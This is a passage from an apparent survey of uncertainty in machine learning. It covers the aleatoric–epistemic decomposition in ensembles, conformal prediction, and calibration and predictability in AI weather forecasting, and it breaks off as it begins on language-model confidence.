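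The rankings were nearly the same. On ImageNet the rank correlations ran from 0.78 to 0.99 (1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation), and on CIFAR-10 eleven of the twelve were at least 0.93. Some of the overlap is genuine, because ambiguous images are rarer in ImageNet and the networks were therefore trained on fewer of them. But Mucsányi and colleagues, using a related formula, estimated this unavoidable correlation at 0.45 or less. They also found two scores, one suited to each kind of uncertainty, with a correlation of only 0.15. Most of the overlap therefore comes from the method of splitting the uncertainty rather than from the photographs.

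They also compared the scores with human judgement. Several annotators had labelled each ImageNet test image, and the researchers treated the entropy of those labels as the true aleatoric uncertainty. Almost every method's score had a rank correlation with it of between 0.37 and 0.46. Because many images tie, even perfect agreement would give a correlation somewhat below 1, but the researchers saw plenty of room for improvement. Human disagreement is an imperfect standard because it can also come from ignorance. Two people may label a photograph differently because it shows two objects, or because neither can tell one breed of terrier from another.

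Some tasks don't require separating the two kinds of uncertainty. When Mucsányi and colleagues used uncertainty to predict which of a classifier's answers were wrong, most methods came within 0.014 of the AUROC of a single ordinary network. On ImageNet, the typical method's AUROC barely changed as the researchers corrupted the images more heavily, even though accuracy fell below 25%. On CIFAR-10, AUROC fell along with accuracy. All these networks had finished training on large datasets, so the results are weaker evidence about models trained on little data, where epistemic uncertainty should be larger and perhaps easier to isolate.

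### Unfamiliar images

Aleatoric scores often detect images unlike the training data better than epistemic scores do, which is the reverse of what the theory suggests. Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, point out that this happened in the 2024 benchmark when both scores came from the entropy formula, and they cite two other studies with the same finding. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, treated three of the ten classes as unfamiliar in both CIFAR-10 and a set of handwritten digits, then tested how well each score told images of those classes from familiar ones. Across networks of different sizes, the average entropy (the aleatoric score) often did better than the disagreement (the epistemic score).

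The top row of the table suggests how this can happen. If every member spreads its probabilities in much the same way for an unfamiliar image, the formula classes the uncertainty as aleatoric, even though it arises because the image is unfamiliar. The opposite failure, in which every member gives the same wrong label a probability of nearly 100%, is worse because both scores are then close to zero.

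Aldomà and colleagues tested five networks trained on CIFAR-10 on a mix of its test images and photographs of house numbers. The house numbers tended to have high total entropy, but their epistemic scores were not systematically higher than those of familiar images. Average disagreement between the networks rose steadily with average entropy. Rejecting the most uncertain images would have caught many house numbers but also discarded many valid pictures.

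The Mahalanobis method, which was built for the task, was the best detector of corrupted images in the 2024 benchmark. It measures how far an image's internal representation in the network lies from those of the training classes. Its score was unrelated to human disagreement, as an epistemic score should be. However, it was also the only method prepared with corrupted images of the same severity as those in the test, and its advantage disappeared when Mucsányi and colleagues made the corruption one level stronger.

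Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) object to this kind of test in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*. They argue that disagreement scores estimate regret, the extra error a model makes compared with the best possible predictor, and that researchers should judge the scores by how well they identify it. A slightly blurred photograph of a cat may be unlike the training photographs and still be easy to label, so a low epistemic score for it would be correct. This objection weakens the evidence against disagreement scores from tests on unfamiliar images, but it doesn't explain the high correlations.

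### What a small ensemble can express

Part of the explanation is arithmetic, because an ensemble's size limits the combinations of average entropy and disagreement it can produce. Christensen and colleagues worked out these limits. Suppose five members choose between two labels, and their average prediction is 98% "cat". Disagreement is greatest when four members give "cat" 100% and the fifth gives it 90%. The total uncertainty is 0.14 bits, of which 0.09 is average entropy and 0.05 is disagreement. At least 66% of the uncertainty therefore counts as aleatoric, whatever its real source. With fifty members, 49 could be certain of "cat" and one certain of "dog". The average prediction and total uncertainty would be the same, but all of the uncertainty would count as epistemic.

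Christensen and colleagues proved this result for two labels and conjectured that it extends to more. The restriction applies when the average entropy of an ensemble with N members is at most 1/N bits, or 0.2 bits for an ensemble of five. Confident predictions fall in that range, and larger networks make more of them. In experiments with networks of 4 to 41 million parameters, the epistemic share of total uncertainty fell to about 20% for the largest, while accuracy improved. A designer could easily misread that fall as evidence that the larger networks had little left to learn.

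Adding members to the ensemble raised the epistemic share but had no clear effect on which score detected unfamiliar images better. Many methods in the 2024 benchmark drew 1,000 predictions per image, which almost eliminates the restricted range, yet their scores were still highly correlated. Ensemble size is therefore only one cause of the correlation.

Disagreement among N members also cannot exceed log₂ N bits, which is 2.3 bits for five members, while total entropy with 1,000 labels can reach almost 10 bits. Aldomà and colleagues note that images that differ greatly in how unfamiliar they are can receive similar scores.

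### Whether the formula measures the right thing

Other critics think a better ensemble would not solve the problem. Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that researchers use the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for many different quantities. "Aleatoric" may refer to the noise in the training data, the noise in the test data, the uncertainty a model would have left after unlimited data, or the average entropy of the ensemble members' current predictions. These quantities can all differ, and the average entropy is at best an estimate of the others. With little data, it can be a very poor one.

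For example, suppose a model has seen no tosses of a coin and gives equal weight to every possible chance of heads from 0% to 100%. Its prediction is 50%, with a total entropy of 1 bit, which the formula splits into 0.72 bits of aleatoric and 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty. Seeing enough tosses will remove the whole bit if the coin has heads on both sides, but none of it if the coin is fair. The 0.28 bits is the average reduction over all the coins that the model allows for, so it may be far from the reduction for the actual coin. In simple simulations where the right answer could be calculated, Bickford Smith and colleagues found that the errors were large when data were scarce and shrank as data accumulated.

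*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) had already found the entropy measures incoherent in several ways. One of its objections, restated in *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026), also applies to this coin. Equal weight on every bias gives 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty, far below the full bit for two members that are certain of opposite results. Yet equal weight on every bias looks like complete ignorance, so it should have the highest possible epistemic uncertainty.

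Bickford Smith and colleagues propose starting from a decision and its possible losses. They define uncertainty as the expected loss from the best available action. For the builder described earlier, if the chance of rain is p, the expected loss is the smaller of 1 − p (covering the site) and 4p (leaving it open). It peaks at 0.8 when the chance of rain is 20%. At 50%, where entropy is highest, it is only 0.5, because covering the site is clearly the better choice. The reducible part of the uncertainty is the amount by which further data from a stated source would lower the expected loss. Estimating that amount requires simulating data not yet collected, which introduces errors of its own.

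In active learning, a program chooses which examples people should label next. The same researchers report that choosing the examples with the highest disagreement scores gave better models than choosing those with the greatest total entropy. Bickford Smith and colleagues suggest that disagreement is a reasonable guide to what a model would learn from the next few labels, even though it is a poor guide to how much uncertainty unlimited data would remove.

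### Ignorance that more data cannot reduce

Textbooks often define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026), Robin Young proves that this definition can contradict the mutual-information measure. The proof's construction amounts to two coins. The training data are all tosses of a fair coin, but the prediction is about a second coin, which is equally likely to have two heads or two tails. Knowing which it has would remove all uncertainty about how it will land, so the mutual-information measure counts the full one bit of uncertainty as epistemic. Yet no number of extra tosses of the fair coin would reduce that uncertainty, although a single toss of the second coin would remove it.

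Young therefore divides uncertainty into three kinds: aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data would reduce, and epistemic uncertainty that only data from another source would reduce. For example, a team with only daylight photographs could spend its whole budget on more of them and learn little about how its classifier will perform at night.

Ensembles can miss this third kind entirely. In Young's experiment, ensembles of eight small networks trained on a noisier version of the problem, in which the unknown coin lands on its favoured side 90% of the time. The true epistemic uncertainty is 0.53 bits. Training covered many simulated coins, half favouring heads and half tails, so the best prediction for a new one is 50%. As the networks approached that prediction, their disagreement fell from 0.33 bits to 0.0005. The entropy formula would then class almost all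 of the one bit of total uncertainty as aleatoric. Calibration tests cannot reveal the error either, because 50% is the correct frequency across many such coins.

The members of an ordinary ensemble learn from one fixed dataset, often with more adjustable weights than examples. For linear models of this type, Young proves that the disagreement between members depends on the scale of their random starting weights. Doubling that scale quadruples the variance between members, although the data and the true uncertainty stay the same. Deep networks are not linear, so the exact formula may not apply to them.

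Young notes that working systems rely on the literal definition of "reducible" whenever they respond to high epistemic scores by collecting more of the usual data. A critic could reply that the word only ever meant reducible by some data, not by more of the same, and Young accepts that few researchers would defend the literal definition.

### The case for keeping the distinction

Sale, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) turn that reply into a general defence of the distinction. According to Alamri and colleagues, they hold that the split always depends on a stated setup, which specifies whether the data, the measured features or the type of model may change. The same uncertainty can be aleatoric in one setup and epistemic in another without contradiction. On this view, the critics have found "flaws of particular mathematical frameworks", and a bad formula for epistemic uncertainty does not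 discredit the concept, just as a bad thermometer does not discredit the concept of temperature. *What Uncertainties Do We Need for Dynamical Systems?* (2026) also keeps the distinction for systems that change over time, but bases the classification on the task and the modelling assumptions.

Alamri and colleagues take a middle position, and their experiments show why the setup matters. They used an artificial problem with known true probabilities and a curved boundary between two classes. A model limited to straight boundaries remained too uncertain no matter how many examples it received. Under the usual interpretation, this excess would count as noise because more data did not remove it. Very small neural networks had a similar excess, which disappeared when the researchers made the networks larger.

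In another of their experiments, a flexible network became more uncertain when it was given more data. It had been overconfident with few examples, and the extra uncertainty brought its probabilities closer to the truth. A fall in uncertainty is therefore evidence of learning only if someone also checks the predictions against reality. Alamri and colleagues derive the familiar entropy terms from a broader formula that includes the gap between model and reality. But that gap can be calculated only when the true probabilities are known, as they were in the artificial problem.

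Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues make a more practical case for the distinction in *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026). They worked with text, and their example is the review "The waiter was efficient, I suppose." A model's prediction about whether this is praise may be uncertain because the training data contained few hedged sentences, or because the sentence itself is ambivalent. They measured epistemic uncertainty by the disagreement between five prediction modules, and aleatoric uncertainty with a separate output trained to predict how much human annotators would disagree.

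On restaurant reviews, the aleatoric score from one version of the system had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the annotators' uncertainty, compared with 0.35 for an ordinary ensemble. Its epistemic score had a correlation of 0.25 with errors, compared with 0.20 for the ensemble. The system had learned from annotators' disagreement, which makes the large gain in the aleatoric score less surprising. It also needs several human labels per example, which most datasets lack, and its accuracy was about 68%, compared with 71% for the ensemble. On a harder dataset of 28 emotions, the aleatoric correlation was only 0.18. Still, the results suggest that using separate evidence for each kind of uncertainty can partly tell them apart, which the entropy formula fails to do.

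Bickford Smith, Young, Sale and Alamri all say that whether uncertainty can be reduced depends on what is allowed to change, and the two camps differ mainly over whether the old terms are worth keeping. The defence of the concept succeeds once the setup is stated, but it does not make disagreement within an ensemble a reliable measure of what the ensemble has yet to learn.

### Conformal prediction

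A user who mainly wants to know how often a classifier will be wrong can avoid the dispute by using conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s. It replaces the single label with a prediction set, a set of possible labels built to contain the true one with a stated frequency. It works with any classifier and does not separate chance from ignorance. For a target of 90%, the procedure can run as follows.

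1. Set aside 99 labelled photographs that played no part in training.
2. Give each one a score, equal to 1 minus the probability that the classifier assigned to the correct label. A high score means that the classifier did badly.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold.
4. For a new photograph, compute the score that each possible label would have if it were correct. The prediction set contains every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

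Suppose the threshold is 0.85. The set for a new photograph then contains every label with a probability of at least 15%. If the classifier gives "cat" 60%, "dog" 25%, "fox" 10% and all other labels 5% in total, the set is {cat, dog}.

The guarantee depends on how the score for the new photograph's true label ranks among all 100 scores, from lowest to highest. If nothing distinguishes the new photograph from the other 99, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1st to 100th, leaving ties aside. The set misses the true label only if that score exceeds the threshold, which happens when it ranks 91st to 100th. The set therefore contains the true label with a probability of 90 in 100, and ties can only increase this. Although 90% of 99 is about 89, the procedure takes the 90th score because the new case counts as the hundredth. In general, with n held-out cases and a permitted error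 rate of α, the threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

This argument doesn't require the classifier to be good or its probabilities to be calibrated. A poor classifier produces larger sets. If its probabilities for ten equally common labels were unrelated to the photographs, the sets would have to contain nine of the ten labels on average. The guarantee would still hold, but the sets would be nearly useless, so a comparison of two systems should consider the size of the sets as well as their success rate.

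The 90% is also an average over possible choices of the 99 held-out photographs. Any one choice may give a threshold that is slightly too low or too high. Across these choices, the long-run success rate has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points with 99 photographs and about 1 point with 999.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The counting argument depends on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 100 cases was equally likely. Random draws from one population satisfy this condition. It fails if the 99 photographs were taken during the day and the new one at night. The classifier's scores will probably be worse at night, so more than 10% of them will exceed the daytime threshold. If 30% do, the sets will contain the true label only 70% of the time, and the sets themselves may not reveal the problem. Conformal prediction therefore does not protect against unfamiliar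 images, where designers most wanted a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee covers the population as a whole. Suppose four fifths of all photographs come from daytime and one fifth from night, in the held-out cases and in use alike. The sets might contain the true label for 95% of the daytime photographs and 70% of the night ones. The overall rate is

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%,

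exactly as promised, but someone with a night photograph faces three times the stated risk of error.

The remedy for known groups is to run the procedure separately on each, with one threshold for daytime photographs and another for night. Each group then has its own 90% guarantee but needs its own held-out cases. With fewer than nine cases, the threshold would fall beyond the end of the list of scores, so the set must contain every label. Splitting the night photographs further by camera, weather and type of animal soon produces groups that small.

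It would be better still to have a 90% guarantee for every individual photograph. Vovk proved in 2012 that no method can usefully provide this without assumptions about the data. For any photograph and any label, such as "fox", we can imagine a second world that is identical except that images almost indistinguishable from this photograph always show foxes. If exact images practically never recur, we can define "almost indistinguishable" so narrowly that the training and held-out data almost certainly contain no such images. The data then look the same in both worlds. A method with the guarantee must include "fox" at least 90% of the time in the second world, so it must do so in the real one too. The same argument applies to every other label, so with ten labels the sets must contain at least nine on average, no matter how good the classifier is. For numerical predictions, such as a temperature,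 the intervals would have to be infinitely long on average.

A useful guarantee for a single photograph requires an assumption, for example that very similar images have similar labels. This is often reasonable, but testing on a finite set of held-out photographs cannot confirm that the assumption holds around every new one.

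## Weather forecasts, whose probabilities are checked every day

Weather forecasters can check their predictions every day against what instruments at thousands of stations record, whereas designers of image classifiers test them on a fixed set of photographs, which may not resemble the pictures they are used on. The daily checks let forecasters measure closely whether an AI model's probabilities are right a few days ahead, but they still disagree about how many days ahead the weather is predictable at all.

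AI forecasts are already routine. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs an AI ensemble alongside its physics-based one. Both often need statistical correction, according to *Statistical versus machine learning-based spatial interpolation of post-processed ensemble weather forecasts* (2026).

### How an AI model produces many futures

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into a grid and solves equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. Small errors in the starting conditions grow as it runs, so forecasting centres run it many times from slightly different starts. ECMWF's ensemble has 50 such runs, or members. If it rains in a town in 15 of them, the forecast is a 30% chance of rain there.

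AI weather models learn from past weather, mostly from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of the atmosphere since the mid-twentieth century. Designers trained many early models to produce a single forecast that minimised squared error. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the possible outcomes. If a storm may pass either north or south of a city, that average is a weak storm spread over both paths, which could not actually occur. Varying the starting conditions of such a model does not produce a good ensemble. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023), in *GenCast*, tried this with GraphCast, a leading model of this type, and the ensemble was consistently overconfident.

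GenCast, which they built at Google DeepMind, produces each member as follows.

1. The model takes the current weather and the weather 12 hours earlier.
2. It starts from a field of random noise and refines it repeatedly until it becomes a plausible state of the atmosphere 12 hours ahead.
3. It feeds this state back in, draws new noise, and repeats the process 30 times to reach 15 days.

Different noise produces a different forecast. The ensemble's members also start from slightly different conditions, which represent errors in measuring today's weather. In tests on 2019 weather, GenCast scored significantly better than ECMWF's ensemble on 97.4% of 1,320 combinations of variable, height and lead time (how far ahead the forecast looks).

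Its successor, FGN, which Google runs under the name WeatherNext 2, needs only one pass through the network for each six-hour step. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes two reasons why its ensemble members differ. To represent aleatoric uncertainty, the program draws 32 random numbers at each step and uses them to shift the network's internal settings in the same way across the whole globe. Because so few numbers affect all 87 million values in a forecast state, neighbouring places are more likely to vary together, as they do in real weather. To represent epistemic uncertainty, the team trained four networks from different random starting points, and each produces 14 of the 56 members.

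Researchers use the same kind of ensemble for photographs, where disagreement between networks proved a poor measure of what they had not yet learned. Checking the combined ensemble against the weather cannot show whether each of FGN's two mechanisms captures the kind of uncertainty it was designed for, but a user who wants the chance of frost only needs the total uncertainty to be right.

Ensembles also now take little computing power. *Efficient probabilistic weather forecasting at quarter-degree resolution* (Choi and Hong, 2026) presents Astra, a model that produces a 50-member ensemble forecast for 15 days in 34 minutes on one consumer graphics card. Its average accuracy equals GenCast's.

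### Scoring a whole distribution

The Brier score applies to events that either happen or do not. For a quantity such as temperature, forecasters use the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

F(z) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be z or lower, y is the actual temperature, and 1[z ≥ y] is 1 if z is at least y and 0 otherwise. At each z, the squared term is the Brier score for the event "no warmer than z", so the CRPS adds up Brier scores over every possible threshold. It is a proper scoring rule, and lower values are better. For an ensemble with members x₁ to x_N, it equals

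CRPS = (1/N) Σᵢ |xᵢ − y| − (1/2N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|

The first term is the average distance between the members and the outcome. The second term rewards spread among the members. Without it, the best strategy would be to give every member the same value. Suppose three forecasts for tomorrow all centre on 20°C.

| Members (°C) | CRPS if it is 20°C | CRPS if it is 23°C |
|---|---|---|
| 20 only | 0 | 3.00 |
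| 19, 20, 21 | 0.22 | 2.56 |
| 18, 20, 22 | 0.44 | 2.11 |

For an outcome of 23°C, the members of the widest ensemble are off by 5, 3 and 1 degrees, an average of 3. The distances between members sum to 16 when each pair is counted twice. Dividing by 18 gives 0.89, and subtracting that from 3 gives a score of 2.11. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the widest ensemble has the best average score. Alet and colleagues trained FGN to minimise the CRPS directly, and its score was on average 6.5% better than GenCast's.

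Two other measures show whether an ensemble has the right width. The spread–skill ratio compares the spread of the members with the error of their average:

spread–skill ratio = √(average variance of the members / average squared error of the ensemble mean)

In a well-calibrated ensemble, the outcome behaves like one more member, so it lies about as far from the mean as the members do. The ratio of the ensemble's spread to its error is then close to 1. If the members typically lie 1.4 degrees from their mean, but the mean is typically wrong by 2 degrees, the ratio is 0.7 and the ensemble is too narrow.

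The rank histogram counts how often the outcome falls in each position among the sorted ensemble members. With 50 members there are 51 possible positions, and if the outcome behaves like another member, the counting argument behind conformal prediction makes them equally likely. The histogram should then be flat, with the outcome above every member about 2% of the time. A U shape means the outcome lands outside the ensemble too often, and a hump means the ensemble is too wide. Like forecaster A's constant 31%, an ensemble of temperatures from randomly chosen past Julys could pass both tests, so forecasters also look at the CRPS.

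By these measures, the best AI ensembles are nearly the right width. FGN's spread–skill ratio is close to 1 at all lead times, and Choi and Hong report that Astra's rises from 0.90 at one day to 1.00 at fifteen. These figures come from comparing the forecasts with an analysis, an estimate that combines observations with a physics-based model to cover the whole grid. Price and colleagues note that this practice favours ensembles that are too narrow at short lead times, because it treats an uncertain starting state as exact.

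AI forecasts do less well when compared with instruments on the ground. In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026), an AI ensemble had ratios of 0.84 to 0.93 for temperature at weather stations and 0.80 to 0.97 for wind. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) found that temperature and rainfall forecasts from several leading models were uncalibrated, especially for extremes.

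### Record-breaking heat

Extremes matter most for warnings, and a model that learns from past weather might fail when a record is broken. To test this, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, compared WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen (the operational version of GenCast) with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. They used forecasts up to five days ahead for every land area in 2022, and counted a temperature as a record if it exceeded every value for the same place, month and hour from 1979 to 2017.

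Forecasting centres rarely publish raw output, so the researchers also included a corrected version of ECMWF's ensemble. The correction, called ensemble model output statistics (EMOS), replaces the members with a bell curve:

mean = a + b × (ensemble mean), variance = c + d × (ensemble variance)

The researchers used forecasts and outcomes from 2018 and 2019 to estimate the coefficients for each place and lead time, and let the mean vary with the season. Where an ensemble has been too cold and too narrow, the correction makes it warmer and wider.

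| Forecast | CRPS gain, 3 days ahead | Brier gain for records, 3 days ahead | Actual records / forecast records | Records above every member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF, raw | – | – | 1.48 | 39–45% |
| ECMWF, corrected | 14% | 14% | 0.72 | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 17% | 21% | 0.94–0.96 | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 25% | 24% | 0.97 | 9–17% |

The gains are relative to the raw ECMWF ensemble, and the last column covers all lead times. The raw ensemble was too narrow, with a spread–skill ratio of 0.65 to 0.7 at short lead times, and records happened 48% more often than it implied. London broke its temperature record on 19 July 2022. In forecasts made 12 hours ahead, all 50 ECMWF members were too cool, while the AI models gave a substantial probability to temperatures near the actual one.

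The correction removed most of the complete misses but gave records too much probability. The total probability that the AI models gave to records was nearly right. They missed 9–21% of records, but this alone does not show that their forecasts were too narrow, because the count includes only days that turned out extreme. Even a perfect ensemble would miss more than 2% of those days.

These results contradict an earlier 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues, which found physics-based models better at forecasting records. Wessel and colleagues attribute the difference to the earlier study's choice of forecasts. It mainly compared a single physics-based run with AI models that forecast an average, and an average will understate extremes even when the model producing it is good. On record days, the single run was hotter than the mean of ECMWF's own ensemble in more than 80% of cases, so it would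 have looked better than that ensemble too.

Whether a case counted as a record often depended on the dataset. ECMWF's operational analysis contained 795,818 record-breaking cases in 2022 and ERA5 contained 622,799, but only 317,268 were in both. When Wessel and colleagues used ERA5 as the truth, much of the AI models' advantage disappeared. ECMWF's ensemble then had the better Brier score for records three days ahead.

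The AI models again did better than ECMWF when checked against 5,778 weather stations, with Brier scores for records 7% to 19% better. But 50–52% of the station records were still above every AI ensemble member, compared with 62–63% for ECMWF. This is probably partly because a forecast for a square about 28 km across smooths out the hottest spots within it. Estimating the risk at one particular place still requires a local correction. The study also covers only one year and one variable, and ECMWF has since made its ensemble's grid finer.

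### Adding an AI ensemble to a blend

Many forecasting centres average several models. Sop Nkuiate, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend*, tested whether adding an AI ensemble improves such a blend. They used temperature forecasts for 130 British sites from November 2024 to January 2025, one to five days ahead. They blended ECMWF's AI ensemble, AIFS-CRPS, with MOGREPS-UK, the Met Office's detailed physics-based ensemble for Britain, and gave the better model at each lead time 80% of the weight.

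MOGREPS-UK was better than the AI ensemble up to day four and worse on day five. The blend was better than either at every lead time. The researchers used scores from the test period itself to choose which model got the larger weight, so the results may make the blend look slightly better than it is.

The gain follows from an identity. If models 1 and 2 have weights w₁ and w₂, then

CRPS of blend = w₁ CRPS₁ + w₂ CRPS₂ − w₁w₂C

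where C measures how far apart the two forecast distributions are. The same holds for the Brier score. Suppose one model gives an 80% chance of rain and another 40%, and it rains. Their scores are 0.04 and 0.36, which average 0.20, but the blended forecast of 60% scores 0.16. The gain of 0.04 would be the same if it stayed dry. A blend always beats the average of its parts when they disagree, though it beats the best of them only if the disagreement is large enough.

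Two days ahead, disagreement between AIFS-CRPS and MOGREPS-UK lowered the CRPS of their blend by about 12%. With ECMWF's physics-based ensemble in place of the AI one, the reduction was 11%, so most of the benefit came from combining different models rather than from AI. For a blend of ECMWF's two ensembles, the reduction was only 9%. The AI model was trained on ERA5, which ECMWF produced partly with its physics-based model, so the two share some errors.

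Blending also widened forecasts that were too narrow, but correction still helped. EMOS improved the AI ensemble's CRPS at all lead times, by about as much as it improved a physics-based ensemble's. Correcting the blend a second time helped further, mainly at short lead times. In *Xaurora* (2026), widening the spread of another AI ensemble similarly improved the CRPS for temperature near the ground by up to 15%, with the largest gains at short lead times, when the raw ensemble was narrowest.

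### The two-week limit

A well-calibrated ensemble shows how uncertain a particular model should be, but not how much of that uncertainty a better model or better measurements could remove. The usual estimate is that forecasts of large-scale weather on individual days cannot be useful beyond about two weeks, however much models and measurements improve.

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) traces the figure to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early model doubled every five days. In 1969 Edward Lorenz gave a deeper reason for a limit, arguing that smaller errors in the atmosphere grow faster. Each halving of the initial error then extends the forecast by less than the one before. If the first halving adds one day, the next half a day, the next a quarter, and so on, the total gain can never exceed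 two days. In ordinary chaos, errors double at a fixed rate, so every halving adds the same amount of time and better measurements could extend forecasts indefinitely. Researchers call the stronger property Lorenz described the butterfly effect. In detailed simulations, tiny errors grow first in storm clouds, spread outward within a day or so, and eventually change the weather across the globe.

Vonich and Hakim challenged the limit with GraphCast. For 732 starting times in 2020, they ran a forecast, compared it with what had happened, calculated how to change the starting conditions to reduce the error, and repeated the process many times. The adjusted forecasts had 86% less squared error at ten days, and the smallest reduction was 77%. For 61 starting times, they extended the procedure to 32 days. The correlation between forecast and actual pressure patterns stayed above 0.6, a common threshold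 for useful skill, until day 27.5, and remained statistically detectable until day 33. The adjustments were no larger than typical errors in estimates of the current weather.

Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the adjustments required knowing the outcome. Vonich and Hakim claim that suitable starting conditions exist. They argue that if a model can follow the real atmosphere for a month from a plausible start, large-scale weather is probably predictable for at least that long, and small-scale errors may affect it only weakly.

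The adjustments might cancel GraphCast's own faults instead of correcting the measurements. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting conditions to another AI model, Pangu-Weather, its squared error at four days fell by only 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. They accept that the adjustments do both. Pangu-Weather may have improved less partly because it cannot use all the adjusted information. The average adjustment also makes physical sense, since it strengthens the tropical circulation, which other evidence suggests is too weak in ERA5.

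In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) kept the starting conditions fixed and adjusted GraphCast's internal weights for each date. Forecasts improved by about as much, which makes the objection harder to dismiss. They then adjusted both together, but accepted a change to the starting conditions only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. This narrowed the gap between the two models' average error reductions from 64% to 10%, which suggests that some of the adjustments correct real errors in the starting conditions. However, some of the agreement comes from selecting changes that improved Pangu-Weather's forecast.

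### Models without butterflies

Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, give a reason to distrust AI models on this question. They ran six AI models and a physics-based model, ICON, from starting conditions that differed by a thousandth of today's measurement errors. In the most detailed version of ICON, the variance between runs grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours, mainly where it was raining.

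None of the AI models reproduced the rapid early growth of very small errors in a physically consistent way. In Pangu-Weather and Aurora, tiny differences grew no faster than large ones, which would imply that better measurements could extend forecasts without limit. The physics-based model ICON indicated a limit of 12 to 13 days. GraphCast, GenCast, FourCastNet and NeuralGCM showed faster early growth, but it came from numerical noise spread across the map regardless of where it was raining. For FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, the noise vanished when the researchers used an ordinary processor instead of a graphics processor. The detailed comparison used a single starting date, but *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) also found that four recent AI models failed to capture the rapid early growth.

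Models that lack the butterfly effect can still forecast well because, as Selz and Craig point out, current measurement errors are large, and the effect dominates only when they shrink to about a tenth of their present size. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trace both the missing effect and the accuracy to training data that leave out small, fast processes. The version of Pangu-Weather with a 24-hour time step gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days and showed no butterfly effect. The version with a one-hour time step showed error growth resembling the effect, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. Hassanzadeh and colleagues suggest that models trained on coarse data learn the average influence of small processes without the fast-growing errors those processes cause.

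If this explanation is right, it weakens Vonich and Hakim's suggestion that the absence of the butterfly effect from an AI model may reflect how weather really works, but it does not establish the two-week limit. The evidence for that limit comes largely from simulations, because nobody can restart the real atmosphere with one small change. ICON also has to approximate small-scale processes, and its figure of 12 to 13 days depends on how much error a user will tolerate. Vonich and Hakim did compare their forecasts with the real atmosphere, but only with hindsight.

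A method for finding such starting conditions in advance would allow a much better test, because a few seasons of ordinary forecasts would show whether skill lasts a month. Failing to find one would prove less, just as failed predictions of life outcomes do not prove that chance caused the failures.

### Why ordinary forecasts are easy to check

Forecasts for the next few days face none of these difficulties. The record-heat study could check each forecast on 351,848 land squares, every day for a year. Neighbouring squares share the same heatwave, so the number of independent tests is much smaller, but still large enough to measure differences of a few percent. Outcomes also arrive quickly. Sop Nkuiate and colleagues fitted their corrections to one October's forecasts and improved the next three months' forecasts, whereas Sivak and colleagues had to wait three years to learn which people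 had a child.

A forecaster who learns each result within days can also adjust when conditions change, widening the stated ranges after too many misses and narrowing them again later. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification* uses an adaptive form of conformal prediction that works this way.

Weather forecasts can be checked against physical measurements, even if analyses disagree about the records. A forecast does not change the weather, whereas medical predictions can be self-fulfilling. Forecasters can therefore compare a neural network with a physics-based model without knowing how the network reached its answer.

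Rare events remain harder to check. For 2020, Choi and Hong could score 732 global forecasts of temperature and wind, each covering more than a million grid points, but forecasts of only 106 tropical cyclones.

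## How well language models' stated confidence matches their results

Unlike a weather ensemble, which produces probabilities directly, a language model produces text. A fluent wrong answer reads much like a right one, so a user needs some other way to get the probability that an answer is correct. The tools for scoring rain forecasts then apply to that probability, with "this answer is correct" as the event.

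### Three ways to get a probability

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Before each token, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer:

P(answer) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 | token 1) × …

An answer made of two tokens with probabilities of 90% and 80% has a probability of 72%. This is how likely the model is to write exactly those words. A correct answer can have a low probability just because there are several ways to phrase it.

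Another method is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and see how often the answers agree. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) measure confidence as the share of answers that match the most common one, so if seven of ten match, the confidence is 70%. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) explains that for longer answers, a method called semantic entropy first groups replies that have the same meaning. Agreement measures how stable an answer is, so a model that makes the same mistake every time scores 100%.

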